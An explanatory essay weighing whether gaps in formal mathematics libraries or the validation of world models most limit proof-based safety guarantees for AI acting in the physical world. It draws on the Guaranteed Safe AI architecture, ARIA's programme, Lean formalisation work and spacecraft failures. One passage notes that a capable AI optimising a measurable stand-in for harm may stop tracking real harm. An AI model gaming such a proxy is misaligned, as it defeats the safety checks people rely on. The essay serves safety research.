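# Is missing formal mathematics the main obstacle to safety proofs about the physical world?

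## World-model safety proofs and the two things that could limit them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. An engineer describes the system and the requirement in a precise logical language, then proves that anything fitting the description meets the requirement. The method developed around computers, and there are now machine-checked proofs about compilers, the arithmetic units of commercial processors and an operating-system kernel. According to *Computational Logic* (2017), engineers increasingly apply it to systems that interact with the physical world, where the description may involve differential equations and the requirement may concern probabilities.

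Some AI safety researchers propose extending the method so that an AI system could act only after a computer had checked a proof that the action is safe according to a mathematical model of the world. Two things could limit such a scheme. The first is missing formal mathematics. Before a computer can check a proof about a power grid, somebody has to write the underlying theory in a form the computer can process, and nobody has yet done this for some of it. The second is uncertainty about whether the model is right, since a flawless proof about a wrong model of the grid gives little reason to trust the grid.

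### The three-part architecture

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the general scheme. The paper has seventeen authors, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" when it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns what could happen next and what the system would observe.
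- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. In the formal definition it gives each pairing of a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) with a world model a score between 0 and 1.
- The *verifier* is an algorithm that computes or estimates that score. At its strongest it produces a proof that other people can check.

The formal definition has the world model return a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, so modellers can leave open whatever they cannot assign probabilities to. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way. The model includes a range of possible human actions, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for every one. They also ask that the model cover all future effects relevant to the specification, if feasible by allowing more than can really happen (a sound over-approximation).

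Suppose a driverless shuttle approaches a barrier at 10 metres per second and must stop at least 1 metre short of it. In the world model, braking slows the shuttle at an unspecified constant rate between 4 and 6 metres per second squared. A body slowing at rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops, which is 12.5 metres at the weakest braking the model allows. A controller that brakes 14 metres from the barrier therefore meets the specification, and a verifier can certify it. But if ice limits braking to 1 metre per second squared, which is outside the model's range, the shuttle needs 50 metres to stop and hits the barrier, even though the proof is correct.

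So a certificate shows that if the world behaves in one of the ways the model allows, the system meets the specification, either without exception or with a stated bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee as holding "with respect to the world model". They also propose monitoring the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate, with a backup controller ready to take over.

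They grade each component on its own scale. For world models, level 0 is no model at all, level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a proof that it soundly abstracts the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model and instead requires safety in all possible worlds. Verifiers are graded from 0 to 10, and level 9 means the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes outright proof. The two scales are independent, so a designer could combine a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model.

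### Proof assistants and formal libraries

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs, and which checks every step. Lean is a widely used one. The Lean community's *Lean and its Mathematical Library* mentions two uses, verifying that programs are correct and writing out abstract mathematics so that a machine can check it.

Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, explain why people trust the result. Lean treats each statement as a type, roughly as "whole number" is a type in a programming language, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A small program called the kernel checks a proof by checking that the object has the claimed type. Every proof has to pass the same kernel, whether it came from a person, an automated search, or an AI system. This is much of the appeal for AI safety, because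 people can check a proof even if they don't trust the AI that produced it.

To avoid proving everything from bare logic, users share their work in formal libraries, which are collections of definitions and theorems that the proof assistant has already checked. Mathlib is the main library for mathematics in Lean, with about 289,000 theorems in September 2026, and Physlib is a younger counterpart for physics. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) point out in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* that the effort of formalising a result depends strongly on what the library already contains. Even a calculation with familiar mathematics can take a lot of preparation if its concepts are missing. A proof's library coverage is the share of the mathematics it needs that is already in a library. If a theorem is missing, the author has to formalise it first or assume it. Lean users mark an assumed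 step with "sorry", which leaves an admitted gap in the proof.

### One formula, three questions

Krippendorf and colleagues give a small example. They define a particle as a record with three entries: a real number for its mass, a real number for its velocity, and a proof that the mass is greater than zero. Nobody can construct a particle without supplying that proof. They define kinetic energy as E = ½*mv*² and state a theorem that E is never negative for any such particle. Lean accepts their proof, which takes three commands. One replaces E by its definition, one retrieves the fact that the mass is positive, and one concludes that a positive number times a positive mass times the square of a real number cannot be negative.

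The proof assistant Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statement. Checking that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions is called *verification*, and it is the only part of the job that Krippendorf and colleagues credit to the proof assistant.

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. If the author had left out the half and typed E = *mv*², the same three commands would prove the same theorem, and Lean would accept it. Doll and Shames warn that Lean guarantees nothing about definitions, and that a slight change to one may make a wrong statement provable. Krippendorf and colleagues suggest proving further facts that the right definition ought to satisfy, much as programmers write tests, but the choice of facts matters. "Doubling the speed quadruples the energy" holds for the mistyped formula too, whereas a theorem equating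 the change in energy with the work done by a force would expose the error.

The model also has to fit the system. The formula ½*mv*² is very accurate for a thrown ball, but for an electron at 80% of the speed of light it gives less than half the kinetic energy that relativity gives (0.32 against 0.67, in units of the electron's mass times the speed of light squared). The theorem that energy is non-negative still holds for the electron. A safety claim that used the formula to calculate how much energy a shield must absorb would be wrong, and the Lean code would not show the error.

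*Validation* means checking that the definitions express what people intended and that the model describes the real system. Krippendorf and colleagues call the first check logical validation and the second experimental validation. Safety specifications need logical validation as much as formulas do. The shuttle's specification concerns the distance to a barrier, so a shuttle can satisfy it and still hit a pedestrian standing in front of the barrier. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a measurable stand-in for a vague notion such as harm may track it well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the stand-in.

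People who work on formal proof already know this. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) lists among its "usual disclaimers" that proofs of correctness concern idealised descriptions, not the physical objects. *Computational Logic* treats validating the model as a complement to proof, with methods ranging from professional judgement to systematic testing.

### Scope, strength and binding constraints

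A shortage of either kind can reduce the scope or the strength of assurance. The *scope of assurance* is the range of systems and claims for which anyone can write a proof. The *strength of assurance* is how much a finished proof should raise confidence that the real system is safe.

Nora Ammann, who directs a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), uses "scope" in nearly this sense in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann pairs scope with "scale", meaning how close verified products get to deployment. Scale differs from strength, since a company could deploy a certificate very widely even if it rested on a poor model.

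Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to quantify the strength of a safety guarantee. Suppose a specification covers *n* steps, and there is reason to believe the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy with a flawless proof then has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ probability of satisfying the specification in reality. Over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and about 90% if ε is one in ten thousand. The true probability may be higher, because a wrong model doesn't always mean an accident. The formula assumes a perfect proof, so better proof-checking cannot raise the figure, and the formula cannot be applied until someone has written the proof.

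Asking which shortage matters more means asking which constraint binds, an idea from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked which reforms a government should attempt first when it can't attempt them all. They advised removing the distortion whose removal would have the largest direct effect, regardless of the distortion's size. For example, abolishing very high taxes on foreign borrowing would do almost nothing for an economy that is short of investment demand but not of savings. In their mathematics, each constraint has a multiplier, the gain from relaxing it slightly, which is zero if the constraint doesn't bind. In the strict sense, then, the binding constraint is the one whose relaxation would improve the result while relaxing the others would not.

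Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are 100 kinds of machine. Formal libraries hold the mathematics needed for proofs about 70 of them, and engineers have well-tested models of 20 of those 70. A certificate worth acting on needs both the mathematics and a tested model, so only 20 kinds of machine can have one. Formalising the mathematics for the other 30 would leave that number at 20, but testing models for ten more of the 70 would raise it to 30. Validation of the models is therefore the limiting factor. If the starting figures were swapped, so that libraries covered 20 kinds and engineers had good models of 70, library coverage would be the limiting factor instead.

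Real cases will be messier. Suppose 5 of the 20 well-modelled machines need mathematics that the libraries lack, so only 15 kinds qualify at the start. More formalisation alone could add 5, and more testing alone could add 55. Both constraints bind, but unequally, which is when Hausmann and colleagues speak of the "most binding" constraint. The time each kind of work takes also matters. If formalising a theory took a week and validating a model took ten years, formalising the mathematics for those 5 might well be the better choice.

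### What "missing mathematics" can mean

A researcher who says "we don't have the mathematics for this" may be complaining of any of three things, and they have different remedies.

The mathematics a proof needs may be well known but missing from the formal library. For example, to prove that a system obeying a differential equation stays near its resting point for all future time, one must first know that the equation has a solution for all future time. Mathematicians have long had theorems that establish this, but Mathlib did not include them in July 2026. Doll and Shames, who are building a Lean library for control theory (the mathematics of steering machines and keeping them stable), therefore concluded that a gap-free Lean proof of stability for such equations was not yet possible.

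Itô calculus, the set of rules for integrating along randomly jittering paths, is a similar case. It dates from the 1940s, and the control of noisy systems relies on it. *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (Coelho, 2026) presents what is, to Coelho's knowledge, the first construction of it in any proof assistant. The work took about 7,900 lines, even though libraries already held most of the prerequisites. Its version of the central formula, Itô's formula, covers only one kind of noise and only functions with bounded derivatives. An engineer could therefore find Itô's formula in a library but not the version a particular proof needs.

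Sometimes the necessary theory has not been invented. A modern power grid combines discrete switching, continuous currents and random demand, and may have a neural network among its controllers. Engineers have separate modelling languages for most of these, and Ammann's programme is looking for a common mathematical framework for combining them. The framework should not require the system to have finitely many states, and it should handle uncertainty both with and without assigned probabilities. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this goal to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most of today's databases. Formalising existing mathematics faster won't produce such a framework, because the theory still has to be developed. The same is at least partly true of a general mathematical definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point to existing proposals but concede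 that harm is hard to formalise.

Other gaps are empirical rather than mathematical. One application that Dalrymple and colleagues list is an AI system that screens requests for DNA synthesis and rejects sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen. The world model they name for it is the relationship between molecular structures and pathology. Biologists learn about that relationship in laboratories and clinics. A complete library of mathematics would not contain it, nor would it contain the grip of a shuttle's tyres on a wet road. A formal proof takes such facts as hypotheses. A physics library such as Physlib could hold a law of friction and many theorems that follow from it, but someone would still have to measure a particular road to show that it obeys the law with a certain coefficient.

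### The question, and what depends on it

More precisely, the question is whether, for a given class of systems and a given safety claim, adding to formal libraries would broaden and strengthen assurance more than improving the checks on models and specifications. In the narrow sense, "missing formal mathematics" means known results that no library contains. Theory that hasn't been invented yet is also missing mathematics, but supplying it takes new research rather than formalizing known results. Missing facts about tyres or pathogens are a validation problem, even when the model that uses them is highly mathematical.

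If the main limit is what formal mathematics libraries cover, funding should go to people and AI systems that formalise differential equations, probability and control theory, and to the reviewers who keep the libraries usable. If the theory itself is lacking, funding should go to mathematicians, though it is less certain when they would produce results. In either case, proofs about new kinds of system should follow once the mathematics is in place, because good models of those systems already exist.

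If validation is the main limit, the same spending would produce more certificates but hardly any more safety. The money would be better spent on test tracks, laboratory measurements, sensors that detect when a system has left the conditions its model covers, and the time of specialists who can read a specification and notice, for example, that it leaves out pedestrians.

Funders already face versions of this choice. ARIA, which has put £59 million behind its programme, dropped a strand of specialised machine-learning research. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper and then the programme's director, explains why in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General AI models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the strand would have developed were likely to arrive anyway. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for the strand went to mathematical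 and software tools. This reasoning complicates the economists' advice, since a constraint that limits progress today may be a poor thing to fund if it will soon ease by itself.

The programme also funds work on checking assumptions. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the work is helping people audit these. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, under clearly stated threat models. A separate team will then attack each verified system.

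## The case that missing formal mathematics is the main obstacle

Anyone arguing for putting mathematics first has to draw on people with different aims. Ammann is deciding what ARIA's programme should build, while the Lean users who complain most about gaps in Mathlib mostly want to do pure mathematics. None of them claims that a better library would fix a bad model. Their points still add up to a serious argument, which starts from the near-truism that people can't prove a claim they can't write down.

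### Claims that nobody can write down yet

Ammann applies this to models. Engineers have to model a system before they can verify anything about it, so a programme that settled on one of today's modelling languages would limit what it could ever verify. The theory goals in the May 2026 thesis show how much a better language would have to cover.

Ammann wants a language that can handle systems with very different kinds of states. A traffic light has a handful of states. A shuttle's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, but two numbers describe each one. The temperature throughout a battery pack is harder to describe, because it has a value at every point and no finite list of numbers gives it exactly. The one restriction in the thesis is that the space of states be σ-compact, which means that a sequence of well-behaved (compact) pieces covers it, as the intervals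 from −1 to 1, −2 to 2, −3 to 3 and so on cover the number line.

The language must also combine different kinds of dynamics, so that one model can describe a power grid's discrete switching, continuous currents and random demand.

The thesis also calls for a single framework that handles two kinds of uncertainty. *Bayesian* uncertainty can be expressed as a probability and revised as evidence comes in. *Knightian* uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty where there is no good basis for choosing any particular probability. The difference can determine whether a system can be proved to meet its specification. Suppose a hospital loses power only if two supply lines fail in the same storm, and each line fails in 2% of storms. If the failures are independent, the hospital loses power in 0.04% of storms. But if nobody knows whether a storm that brings down one line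 tends to bring down the other, the figure could be anything from 0 to 2%, and nobody can prove that the hospital meets a specification allowing at most 1%. A language that allows only one probability distribution would force the engineer to guess how the failures are related, and the proof would depend on that guess.

Safety specifications also have to be written in a formal language. One example in the thesis is an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, so the model has to support reasoning about what would have happened if nothing had been done.

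Much of this common language has not been invented yet. The thesis describes the approach as a bet on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine. In category theory, circuits, flow charts and several kinds of modelling diagram are all instances of one idea. So the argument supports the need for new research more than the narrower claim that the problem is known mathematics that nobody has written in Lean.

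Better evidence for the narrower claim comes from quantum computing. In *AxQM*, Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026) turned most of a standard textbook into 1,019 Lean statements for AI systems to prove. Early on, they found a gap in Mathlib. Physicists compare two quantum states by computing their inner product, a number that measures how much the states overlap. Multiplying the first state by a complex number *c* multiplies the inner product by the complex conjugate of *c*. Mathlib could express this for a machine made of two parts, but the more general notion needed for a machine with several registers allowed only multiplication by *c* itself. Yin and colleagues had to edit 24 of Mathlib's files before they could use its standard theory of inner products for such machines.

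This is textbook physics with finitely many dimensions, yet the standard library couldn't express it. The repair was one modest generalisation, though, and by September 2026 it was already under review for inclusion in Mathlib. The larger task came afterwards, when Yin and colleagues needed 3,519 further definitions and other declarations just to state the problems, and about 7,000 more to prove them.

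Infinite-dimensional spaces are a bigger gap, and quantum mechanics needs one even to describe the position of a single particle. Yin and colleagues leave them out. In *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025) chose between two published proofs of their theorem. They rejected the one that uses infinite-dimensional spaces, partly because these are technically harder and partly because Mathlib covers them less well.

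Missing theorems are less of an obstacle than missing definitions, because a result can often be proved without the missing theorem. One exercise in the quantum textbook is to prove that every quantum channel (a process that turns quantum states into quantum states) leaves some state unchanged, and the hint is to use Schauder's fixed-point theorem. Mathlib had neither that theorem nor the simpler, related theorem of Brouwer. Kudryashov (2024) had listed both as gaps two and a half years earlier in *What's missing in Mathlib?*. Yin and colleagues proved the result without either theorem, using an averaging argument that works because quantum channels are linear.

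### How much is missing, and how much of it matters

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, made the best-known complaint about definitions. In *What definitions are missing in mathlib?* (2025), he told other Lean users that missing definitions were becoming "a major bottleneck for growth". Definitions are hard to write well. He and his colleagues had just exchanged around 200 messages about a single master's-level definition, and they hadn't finished.

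He later estimated that adding fewer than 1,000 definitions to Mathlib would unlock most of modern mathematics. His group had gone through about 250 recent papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and listed about 100 definitions that Mathlib lacked. He allowed another 100 for a second journal and two supporting definitions for each of these 200, for a total of 600.

Other Lean users thought this estimate far too low. Commelin (2026), in *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, guessed at least ten times as many. Mathlib already had about 124,000 definitions, so if only 1,000 were missing it would be 99% complete, but Commelin felt it was closer to 10%. Robin Carlier pointed out that one entry on the list would take at least a hundred non-trivial definitions to reach. Joseph Myers estimated that covering modern mathematics would take more than 100 graduate textbooks with more than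 100 new definitions in each, or over 10,000 in total. Buzzard then narrowed his claim to "under 1000 key definitions", each of which may need others along the way. Much of the disagreement was about what to count, and the size of the job is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

Buzzard's group has since published firmer evidence in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). They took all 207 papers that the Annals published between 2020 and mid-2026 and rated how hard it would be to state each main theorem in Lean, without proving it. The grades ranged from theorems whose definitions were all in Mathlib to those whose missing definitions would take a major research project to supply. Over ten months they stated 50 of the theorems by hand, but none of the 74 in the two hardest grades.

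The speed of the proofs that followed is probably the best evidence that definitions are the bottleneck. Browning and colleagues released the 50 statements without proofs on 17 August 2026, and by 2 October formal proofs of 40 had been accepted. Submitters had varying amounts of human help and may have worked from the published papers. Even so, proving four-fifths of the theorems took less than seven weeks, while stating all 50 had taken ten months. AI systems could write definitions too, but someone has to check that a definition means the right thing, which Lean can't do. When the group ran AI audits on its 50 hand-reviewed statements, it found mistakes in 11.

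All this concerns pure mathematics, and Buzzard was not talking about AI safety. Browning and colleagues name nine areas whose theorems are often "essentially impossible to even state right now". Three have obvious physical uses. Riemannian geometry describes curved spaces, such as the possible configurations of a robot arm; symplectic geometry underlies the mechanics of systems that conserve energy; Lie theory deals with rotations and other continuous symmetries. The other six, including Shimura varieties, moduli stacks and automorphic representations, come mostly from the most abstract parts of geometry and number theory, and a certificate for a power grid seems very unlikely to need them.

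Even in the three relevant areas, the *Annals* is a demanding standard. For example, an engineer can write a drone's orientation as a 3×3 matrix without any general theory of Lie groups.

Coverage looks thin in several of the subjects that physical models use most. Browning and colleagues stated 8 of 13 theorems in combinatorics and 20 of 50 in number theory, but only 2 of 29 in partial differential equations (the mathematics of heat, fluids and fields), 3 of 27 in differential geometry and 4 of 14 in probability. These shares partly reflect their choice of papers, since they started with the easiest ones while trying to cover many subjects. Partial differential equations posed a further difficulty because it wasn't always clear what "solution" meant in a paper. The word can mean a smooth function that satisfies the equation exactly, or one of various weaker notions.

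Buzzard's list of about 100 entries gives a similar picture. On a generous count, perhaps a tenth of them would help to describe a physical system, including Markov chains (random processes whose next step depends only on the present state) and the Boltzmann equation for gases. The 2025 discussion added Sobolev spaces, the usual setting for modern work on partial differential equations, as well as Brownian motion and the Itô integral, for which Coelho has since built a first version. A list drawn from the *Annals* will also miss mathematics that engineers need but elite journals rarely print. A contributor to the thread that Commelin started remarked that Mathlib still had no network flows, the undergraduate theory of how much a network of pipes or cables can carry. So some mathematics that matters for physical safety is missing, but much less than the headline estimates suggest, and nobody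 seems to have counted how much.

### From known laws to formal models

Nothing so far shows that filling the gaps would be enough. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wants society's infrastructure to have safety proofs, comes closest to arguing that it would. He was replying to the sceptic Andrew Dickson, who had objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules.

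Omohundro answered that physics does have one. The Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's general relativity together cover everything in ordinary experience, up to energies of around 10¹¹ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves fewer than 10 electronvolts, so everyday matter is about ten billion times below the top of the tested range. Each branch of engineering has its own rules for safe design and its own models of materials and machines, which experiments and arguments connect to the fundamental laws. On this view, most of the knowledge already exists, and the remaining work is to write it in a language like Lean, which some groups have begun to do.

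Omohundro added that engineers can choose what to build. A well-known theorem shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Software verification doesn't require checking every possible program, so the theorem doesn't make it hopeless, as critics sometimes conclude. A programmer who allows only loops that count down from a fixed number knows that they all stop. Omohundro wants engineers to design physical systems the same way, so that the safety proof is feasible from the start.

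Formalising more physics might make certificates stronger as well as more numerous, because it lets engineers replace assumptions about one system with more general ones that people have tested in many other settings. An engineer certifying a driverless shuttle could assume the braking-distance formula *v*²/2*a*. With calculus in the library, the engineer needs to assume only that the shuttle slows at a constant rate, and can derive the formula from that. With a theory of friction as well, the engineer can derive the constant rate from the grip of the tyres. A friction coefficient of 0.5, for example, gives about 4.9 metres per second squared. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, describes Physlib as growing in this way. Contributors pick a convenient starting point, derive its consequences, and may later derive the starting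 point from something deeper.

The difficulty is the number of steps. No library of formal mathematics contains a derivation from the Standard Model to the behaviour of a tyre, and Omohundro's critics doubt that the levels of physics connect as neatly as his argument requires. Some individual steps are within reach. Yin and colleagues mention efforts to formalise how the Vlasov equation, which treats a plasma as a continuous cloud, arises from the motion of the plasma's particles. They also mention work on power-flow analysis, which is closer to what a grid operator would want. Even with a full derivation, someone would still have to measure the tyre's friction coefficient.

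### Whether libraries make proofs cheaper

Coverage also affects the cost of a proof, as Krippendorf and colleagues pointed out.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Lean4Physics* (2025) on 200 college-level and competition physics problems, which they wrote as Lean statements. They also built a library of units and basic laws called PhysLib (a separate project from Physlib). Eight AI models each had sixteen attempts at every problem with the library in the prompt and sixteen without it. On average, the models solved 11.75 percentage points more of the problems with the library. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 7.5% to 39.5%.

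The average is misleading, though, because Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4, which went from 2% to 34.5%, account for about two-thirds of the total gain. GPT-4o gained 11 points, and the other five models gained between 3 and 4.5 each. Three of those five were specialist provers trained on Lean mathematics. It looks as if the big general models could learn an unfamiliar library by reading it, and the specialists mostly couldn't. The three big models solved none of the 34 hardest problems, which draw most heavily on the library, even with it.

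Leaving a library out of the prompt is also different from the library not existing. The problems still used PhysLib's definitions, so a model without the library in its prompt had to prove statements that used unexplained terms. The experiment therefore measures how much knowing a library helps. If PhysLib had not existed, Li and colleagues could not have written the problems in that form.

The laws of physics are assumptions in these problems. In one problem, an object's position after *t* seconds is 3*t*² − 2*t* metres, and the task is to prove that its acceleration is 6 metres per second squared and its initial velocity is −2 metres per second. The hypotheses include the general formula for position under constant acceleration, ½*at*² + *v*₀*t*, so the proof only has to match the two expressions to get ½*a* = 3 and *v*₀ = −2. A system that scores better on such problems can prove more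 conclusions from given laws, but its score is not evidence that any real object obeys them.

All eight models are now out of date, and 2026 results make the cost argument look weaker. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested three small specialist provers on the same problems, using a method that breaks a proof into subgoals and gives more attempts to the promising ones. Without the library, this method did almost as well as ordinary sampling with it. Better search can therefore make up for some missing knowledge, at least for provers that gained only a few points from the library. Costs have fallen too. *FormalScience* (2026) reports that one physicist, working with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced 200 physics statements with complete Lean proofs within a month for about $50. At that price, the cost of proving is unlikely to hold back textbook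 physics. Library coverage probably still matters a great deal for harder material where the definitions are missing.

### Errors that formalisation has caught in physics

Formalisation can also strengthen assurance by exposing mistakes in mathematics that people already rely on. The clearest case involves the two-Higgs-doublet model, a popular extension of the Standard Model of particle physics that adds a second Higgs field of the same type. The model's potential, a formula for the energy stored in the fields, must be stable, meaning that it has a lower bound. A widely cited 2006 paper gave a condition for stability. Tooby-Smith set out to add this condition to Physlib as a routine exercise and found that it was wrong.

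The potential has the form *V* = *K*·*J*₂(**k**) + *K*²·*J*₄(**k**), where *K* is a positive number that measures the overall size of the fields and **k** is a vector of length at most 1, which can be thought of as a direction. The 2006 condition requires that, in each direction, either *J*₄ is positive, or *J*₄ is zero and *J*₂ is not negative. This gives the potential a lower bound in each direction, but it doesn't guarantee a single lower bound for all directions. Where *J*₂ is negative and *J*₄ is positive, the lowest value in that direction is −*J*₂²/(4*J*₄).

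Tooby-Smith's counterexample has *J*₂ = *k*₂ and *J*₄ = (1 − *k*₁)², which satisfies the condition. In the direction *k*₁ = cos *t*, *k*₂ = −sin *t*, where *t* is a small angle, the floor is roughly −1/*t*², or about −100 at *t* = 0.1 and −10,000 at *t* = 0.01. The floor drops without limit as the angle shrinks, so the potential is unstable. A correct condition requires that *J*₄ is never negative and that a single constant *c* satisfies *J*₂² ≤ 4*cJ*₄ in every direction where *J*₂ is negative. Lean has checked both the counterexample and the corrected condition.

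As far as Tooby-Smith knows, this is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalisation. He chose the paper because it looked likely to be right, and it was among the first research papers anyone tried to formalise, so he worries that many other papers contain errors. One case is too few to estimate how many. This error seems to have done little damage, since it affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and he expects little effect on later work. Still, a safety engineer could easily make the same mistake by showing that a machine's temperature has some limit in each operating condition and concluding that one limit covers them all.

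The generalized quantum Stein's lemma, which Meiburg and colleagues formalised, is a weaker example. It describes how quickly the risk of mistaking one quantum state for another falls as an experimenter measures more copies. Researchers found a gap in the original proof in 2023 without using Lean, and Hayashi and Yamasaki (2024) gave a new proof in *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma*. Formalising the new proof revealed only minor imprecisions. For instance, one step subtracted quantities that might be infinite, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

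Even that small catch depended on a choice of definition. Lean libraries often assign a default value to an undefined expression, so that dividing by zero gives zero. Meiburg and colleagues point out that they could not have caught the slip if they had followed this convention and replaced the infinite values with zero.

Lean catches mistakes in a proof, but it can miss mistakes in the statement being proved. Yin and colleagues found such a mistake in another group's benchmark, and it closely resembles the Higgs error. The task was meant to say that an approximation error *f*(*m*) shrinks at least as fast as 1/*m*, which requires one constant *K* such that *f*(*m*) ≤ *K*/*m* for every *m*. The Lean version allowed a different *K* for each *m*, so anyone can choose *K* = *m*·*f*(*m*) and prove the statement for any *f*, including one that never shrinks. In the Higgs paper, the confusion between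 one bound for all cases and a separate bound for each was in the reasoning, and the attempt to formalise it exposed the error. In the benchmark, the same confusion was in the theorem that Lean had to check, and it took human readers to notice it.

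## The case that checking models against reality is the main obstacle

Readers found the mistake in that benchmark by comparing a formal statement with an idea they already understood, but anyone who checks a model of a machine has to compare the mathematics with the machine itself. Several critics of safety proofs think the value of the proofs depends much more on this comparison than on any gap in a library of formal mathematics.

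Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes this case most fully. He argues that proofs concern systems of symbols, not the world. An engineer can prove things about a mathematical description of a driverless car, but the car will differ from the description in ways the proof doesn't cover. Dickson expects, at most, a guarantee about a rough approximation of the car's behaviour over a short period. He still expects formal verification to help make cars and drones safer and to keep bugs out of power plant software. He disputes the stronger claim, which he attributes to Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, that a proof could guarantee, for example, that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous pathogen.

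### What proofs could have done for lost spacecraft

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool called PropCheck on part of its landing system. According to Dickson, this ruled out failures from bugs in the onboard software, but not failures from the physics of the landing, or even from a defective transistor in the computer. He adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. If each failure has a single cause, perfect software proofs would prevent about 10 of the 50 failures expected in 100 such missions and leave the other 40.

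PropCheck's guarantee was narrower than Dickson suggests. Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars* describes engineers using PropCheck alongside simulation to check the design of the terrain-navigation system, which works out the lander's position from images of the ground. The article also discusses signals that pass between parts of a circuit with separate resets, so the proof seems to have concerned a digital circuit rather than the onboard software as a whole. Unlike simulation, the tool could explore every state of the design. It ruled out bugs for all "legal" inputs, but somebody still had to decide which inputs were legal.

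The 20% figure comes from an analysis of failed probes launched between 1960 and 2020. The early ones carried hardly any software, so the share could well be higher for a modern lander that steers itself to the ground. But proofs about code would not prevent every failure that involves software.

In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, examined five accidents from the late 1990s in which software played a part. In most of these accidents, the components met their specifications, and the failure came from how they interacted.

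One of the five was the loss of Mars Polar Lander, whose cause isn't known for certain. Sensors in its three legs signalled contact with the ground, but they also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the programmers didn't allow for it. The most likely explanation is that the software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres up, and the craft hit the ground at 22 metres per second. A proof that the code met its requirements would still have succeeded.

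On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the main and backup guidance computers received the same unexpected value and both shut down, as they were designed to. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4. They had planned for random hardware faults, which a backup computer protects against, but both computers ran the same program.

Proofs might have saved at least one of the five, Mars Climate Orbiter. It entered the Martian atmosphere too low because one program supplied thruster data in English units where another required metric ones. A proof assistant with a library of units, like the one Li and colleagues built for their physics problems, can reject such a mismatch if both programs are part of the same formal description.

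The Titan rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit in 1999 is harder to classify. An engineer had entered one constant in the guidance software wrongly, and the error wiped out the rocket's measurements of its own roll. A proof that used the intended constant would have been correct but would not have prevented the failure. Comparing the software's output with reality would have taken little effort. On launch day the software showed a roll rate of zero, when it should have shown the Earth's rotation, but nobody had the job of monitoring that number. Validation can therefore be the weak point even where the science is easy, because an organisation doesn't assign anyone to do it.

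### Where verified software went wrong

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three programs that, unlike the software in Leveson's five accidents, had machine-checked proofs. The programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each keep copies of the same data on several servers and have to keep the copies consistent when messages are lost. The proofs cover the protocols, the rules the servers follow to reach agreement, which are notoriously hard to get right.

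Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and ran the programs with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and interrupted writes to disk. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it. They found 16 bugs, but none were in the protocols, even though they worked for more than eight months and searched specifically for protocol bugs.

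Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Chapar's algorithms, for example, required a reliable network, but the shim sent messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate them. One lost message could stop a server's users from ever seeing an update. Verdi's programmers assumed that every entry in a log on disk would be complete, so if a crash interrupted a write, the server crashed again at every attempt to restart.

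One of the eleven bugs was in code that Verdi's tools generated from verified source code. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing entries ran out of memory and crashed. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

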